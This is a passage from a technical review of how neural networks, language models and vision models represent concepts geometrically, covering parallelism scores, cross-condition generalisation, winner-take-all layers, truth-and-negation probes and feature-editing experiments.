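More noise during training improved transfer in Vafidis and colleagues' experiments but made Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi's tanh networks less abstract. The difference may come from where the noise enters. Vafidis and colleagues added it to the coordinates before the nonlinear transformation, where it carries information about distance, whereas Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi added it directly to the inputs.

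Most neurons in the recurrent networks and the transformers responded to both coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues point out that metrics such as MIG and DCI might therefore miss the structure they found with decoders.

### Winner-take-all layers

Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, studied networks that give each concept its own neurons. These networks have several groups of neurons near the output, and only the most active neuron in each group fires. The inputs are nonlinear mixtures of properties with several categories each, such as five colours.

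They prove that each neuron in such a network represents exactly one category if the network solves enough different tasks perfectly and the groups match the properties in number and size. The difference between two categories is then the same vector in every context, so PS would be 1. D would also be 1, because each neuron carries information about only one property. But MIG would be low, because several neurons in a group carry information about the same property.

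In practice, researchers seldom know the number of categories, so Gutheil and colleagues also trained networks with more neurons than necessary. They checked whether every category had a set of neurons that fired only for that category, and whether one of those neurons fired whenever the category was present. Four of the five networks solved all the tasks perfectly and passed this check. The fifth encoded 28 of the 30 categories correctly.

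This looser check no longer guarantees a PS of 1. Suppose that neuron 1 fires for red squares, neuron 2 for blue squares and neuron 3 for all circles. The code passes the check for shape, because an object is a square whenever neuron 1 or neuron 2 is active. But the shape vector is (1, 0, −1) for red objects and (0, 1, −1) for blue ones, so PS is 0.5. A linear classifier that learned shape from red objects would place blue squares exactly on its boundary. Similarly, in the fifth network, more than one neuron could represent the same category, and which one fired carried information about another property.

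Gutheil and colleagues also tested transfer by training a classifier on inputs in which one property always had the same value, then testing it on inputs with other values of that property. The AUROC was 0.999 for the winner-take-all code and 0.864 for the original mixed inputs.

This test resembles CCGP, but the classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear one. Such a classifier can learn "neuron 1 or neuron 2" if its training data include both. AUROC also does not depend on a threshold, so the result does not show that a linear probe with a fixed threshold would have transferred equally well.

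## Measurements in large language and vision models

Large pretrained models learn from broad collections of text or images, not from a task built around a few labelled concepts. To apply the same measures to them, researchers have to create a set of prompts or images after training that covers every combination of the concepts.

### Inferring a hidden context from one mistake

Zeng and Wang used a text version of the monkeys' task, in which a language model reads one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns 25 or 5 dollars and a wrong one earns nothing. The correct answers to all four words reverse without warning every 15 to 32 trials. After one mistake, a model that tracks the hidden context can reverse its answers to the other three words, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

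Eleven Llama and Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, each completed 30 sessions. A session counted as showing inference if, after a switch and one mistake, the model's accuracy on the next new word was significantly above chance. About 16% of the sessions met this criterion, and the share was higher for larger models.

The eight conditions combine context, response and reward. Zeng and Wang joined the activations from all the intermediate layers into one vector per trial and measured them twice, just before the word appeared and just before the model answered. The results for context were:

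| Measure | Before the word: no inference | Before the word: inference | After the word: no inference | After the word: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS (best of 24 pairings) | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

All six differences between the two kinds of session were statistically significant. Other variables did not show the same pattern, so inference was not associated with a better representation of everything. After the word appeared, the response was easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its PS was lower, as were the reward's PS and CCGP. In sessions with inference, the PS of context was lower on trials the model got wrong than on trials it got right.

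Lower relative noise is a simpler explanation for the increase in PS before the word appears than a more consistent direction. The words come in random order, so the activations cannot yet depend on which word is next. The four conditions within each context should therefore have nearly the same mean, and the true PS should be close to 1. (Zeng and Wang dropped incorrect trials, which could cause small differences.) The measured score is lower because each mean comes from only 15 trials. If noise is the only reason, it adds about 67% to the squared length of the context vectors in sessions without inference and 42% in sessions with it. In that case, the two contexts are further apart relative to the noise in sessions with inference, but the directions are no more parallel.

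CCGP raises a different problem because it drops sharply when the word appears. The eight conditions in this task pair each of four words with each of two contexts. In 12 of the 16 splits, the two conditions withheld from the classifier's training contain different words. If "baf" is withheld from the first context and "zir" from the second, the classifier can learn that "baf" indicates the second context, which is wrong for the withheld trials. In the lowest third of the layers, where the words were already easy to tell apart, CCGP for context was only 0.29, far below chance, although PS was slightly positive (0.14).

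Zeng and Wang also trained classifiers on two of the words in both contexts and tested them on the other two, which avoids this problem. CCGP was 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it, close to the decoding accuracy in the same analysis (0.788 and 0.862). The value of 0.666 therefore greatly underestimates how well the context direction transfers between words. The difference between sessions with and without inference remains.

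The choice of pairing matters less for PS. When each context vector compares a word with itself, the average cosine is 0.407 without inference and 0.495 with it. Searching all 24 pairings raises both values by about 0.06.

Two further experiments tested whether the geometry contributes to the behaviour. In the first, fine-tuning the models on text from the task, with new words, raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%. The PS of context rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and its CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666, although the training objective had no geometric term. In the second, 43% of sessions showed inference after the models were trained only on the penalty that makes difference vectors parallel. Applying the penalty to the highest third of the layers raised accuracy after a switch by 21 percentage points, while applying it to the lowest third had little effect.

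The second experiment is better evidence that parallel directions help, because it changed the geometry directly. But the penalty uses the true context of every trial, so training also gives the network information about which trials share a context. Comparing it with training that uses the same labels but doesn't require parallel directions would show how much of the improvement comes from parallelism.

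### Layers of a vision model and translated words

Yang and colleagues gave DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, 4,000 rendered images of red and blue cubes and spheres. They averaged the activations over the parts of each image and computed the PS of shape after each of the model's 24 blocks. The score increased through the layers, as their theory of linear networks predicts for targets that are more consistent than the inputs. The agreement is only qualitative, because DINOv3 had no shape or colour labels as targets.

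Yang and colleagues had found that a nonlinear step tends to weaken PS, so they tested the effect of removing one. Each transformer block contains a small network that applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and adds its output to the residual stream. They replaced GELU with a function that returns its input unchanged, but only in the block just before the measurement. In DINOv3, this raised or preserved the PS of shape in every layer.

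In Gemma 4, they made the same change in the last block and measured the 18 translation directions again:

| Average over 18 translation directions | Original | Nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between word pairs | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The cosine rose for all 18 translation directions. By the identity for averages, the typical angle between a difference vector and the mean direction fell from about 62 to 60 degrees. Probe accuracy improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18 directions and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for French–Spanish. Each test set contains 80 words, so that drop is one word, and the average gain is less than one word. The 18 results are also not independent, because 15 of the directions start from English.

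The increase in cosine is more convincing than the improvement in the probes, but its cause remains uncertain. Removing GELU also changes the size of the block's output, which changes how much the block contributes to the residual stream. Rescaling that output while keeping the nonlinearity would be a useful control. Using the resulting directions for monitoring or steering would also require testing them on the original activations.

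The English–Spanish word list pairs "metal" with "metal". Since each word is presented on its own, the difference vector should be zero and its cosines undefined, so the list should exclude such pairs.

### Averages and single examples

The scores for DINOv3 and Gemma 4 are not comparable, because DINOv3's are computed from averages over about 1,000 images per condition and Gemma's from single word pairs. We can measure the effect of averaging by dividing Gemma's word pairs into two groups, treating the groups as two contexts, and averaging the difference vectors within each.

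Let p be the average cosine between single vectors of length 1, and let each group contain g of them. The expected dot product of the two group averages is p. The expected squared length of each average is [1 + (g − 1)p]/g. The cosine between the averages is therefore about

g·p / [1 + (g − 1)p]

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer. For Gemma's average of 0.207, it gives:

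| Word pairs in each average | Cosine between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.91 |

The same 80 word pairs can thus score 0.21 or 0.91, and both values are correct because they measure different things. The score of 0.91 indicates that the language direction found from one large group of words will be similar to the direction found from another. The score of 0.21 means that moving an English word along the average direction reduces the squared distance to its translation by only about a fifth.

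Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found a similar gap when they compared different models. They took 25 vision models and 19 language models, standardised their activations, and rotated one model's space to match another's as closely as possible. They then tested whether the vector from one item to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points the same way in both models, whereas a parallelism score compares vectors within one model.

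| Models compared | Cosine for single samples | Cosine for concept averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.31 | 0.49 |

For untrained networks, the cosine was close to zero. Shang and colleagues suggest that each sample mixes concepts, so the vectors between samples are noisier versions of the vectors between concepts. This is plausible, but the single samples were photographs and captions from one dataset and the concept averages came from another, so the difference in data may explain part of the gap.

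The two vision models probably disagree partly because they arrange the concepts themselves somewhat differently. If the disagreement came only from peculiarities of single images, averaging just four vectors would raise the cosine from 0.45 to about 0.77, but averages over whole image classes reached only 0.73.

A score computed from condition means should therefore be reported with the number of inputs per mean and, where possible, the cosines for single matched pairs. Correcting for sampling noise does not replace these cosines, because the correction estimates the score for perfectly measured means and does not show the variation between examples, which is a property of the model.

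### Truth and negation

The truth of a statement is one of the concepts that people most want to read from a language model, because a reliable probe could help to detect lies. Together with the statement's *polarity* (affirmative or negated), it gives four conditions:

| Statement | Truth s | Polarity c | Product s·c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
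| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, even if the statement is negated. A model that ignored the word "not" would represent the product instead of truth, and truth would have a PS of −1.

In 2024, researchers already knew that classifiers trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by fitting the activations for each set of statements with the formula

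activation ≈ mean of the set + s·t_G + s·c·t_P

Here t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. In our decomposition, t_G is the effect a and t_P is the interaction component d. The polarity effect b does not appear because each set was either all affirmative or all negated and had its own mean.

A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns a + d, and true and false negated statements hardly differed along that direction. This suggests that a and d had similar lengths, which would put PS near zero. Classifying by t_P alone gave high accuracy on affirmative statements but almost none on negated ones. The general direction t_G worked for both, including on topics left out of the fit. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in models from the Llama and Gemma families. They re-centred each set first, so this tests the direction but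 not the threshold.

Later work shows that the interaction differs between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
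| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. For a difference-of-means probe with equal noise in all directions, even a slightly positive PS would meet that threshold. The results are therefore better evidence that PS changes sign than that the largest models have a single truth direction.

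Training after the initial stage can also change the sign. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, with versions of them after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements about cities was applied to negated ones. The results, converted from the sensitivity measure d′ to AUROC, were:

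| Model | Base | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus | 0.16 | 0.98 |

In the base models, the probe mostly ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is the product in the table above. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked most negated statements correctly. Decoding accuracy would not have shown this change, because a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly in all four cases.

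Uneven noise could also push the AUROC below 0.5, but the probe and decoding results together fit a code in which d was longer than a before fine-tuning and shorter than a afterwards.

Bao and colleagues found much smaller differences between base and fine-tuned models, possibly because they measured activations at the end of a bare statement, whereas Laubrock measured them where the model was about to answer a question about the statement's truth. A truth direction is therefore specific to a prompt and token position as well as a model and layer.

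Truth may also have more structure than two values can represent. A binary analysis makes the direction from true to false the exact reverse of the direction from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares separate directions for "is true" and "is false". The average cosine between them across 16 models was above −1, so they were not exact opposites. PS cannot detect this because it starts from a single difference between the two values.

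### Can one concept change without the others?

A model may represent a concept clearly without using it in its answers. In Laubrock's experiments, the Apertus base model's activations separated true from false negated statements perfectly, but its answers tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe alone could not show which activations affected the answers, but copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model helped to identify them. In Apertus, copying layer 10 activations from the tokens after the statement transferred 96% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In OLMo 2, copying layer 12 activations from the statement itself transferred 82%.

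In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts that look separate can also be changed separately. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and examined sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well disentangled by their DCI scores. Most features tracked only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

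For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they then chose the feature with the largest estimated influence and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Two ratios summarise the results:

- *Independence* is the effect of a value's own feature on that value, divided by the summed effects of other concepts' features on it.
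- *Selectivity* is the effect of a feature on its own value, divided by its summed effects on the values of other concepts.

Effects are measured as absolute values, so opposite changes cannot cancel. When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the autoencoders' training data, average independence was 0.28 to 0.31 in Pythia and 0.21 to 0.22 in Gemma. Average selectivity was 0.27 to 0.33 in Pythia and 0.25 to 0.30 in Gemma. These ratios depend on the number of values in the sum. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect, which is still a lot of interference for features with high disentanglement scores. A few features had much higher selectivity, above 1.

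Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1). They interpret this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, but effects on a linear readout also add when the directions overlap. For example, in the parallelogram with a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), a colour probe with weights (1, 1, 0) responds equally to both edits. The colour edit adds 2a and raises the probe's output by 4, the shape edit adds 2b and also raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 8.

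This distinction also applies to PS. A high score suggests that adding the shape vector will have a similar effect on red and blue objects, provided that later layers respond roughly linearly. It does not indicate whether the edit will leave colour unchanged.

The experiment is a limited test of geometric measures. It used sparse-autoencoder features, not difference vectors with a known PS, and changed one feature per concept even though the concepts were spread over at least ten features. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also cause side effects that a smaller change would not.

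One could test PS causally by adding a concept's difference vector from one context to activations from another, then checking whether the model's output matches its output after adding the second context's own vector. Tracking the outputs for other concepts would also show whether the edit affects only the intended concept.
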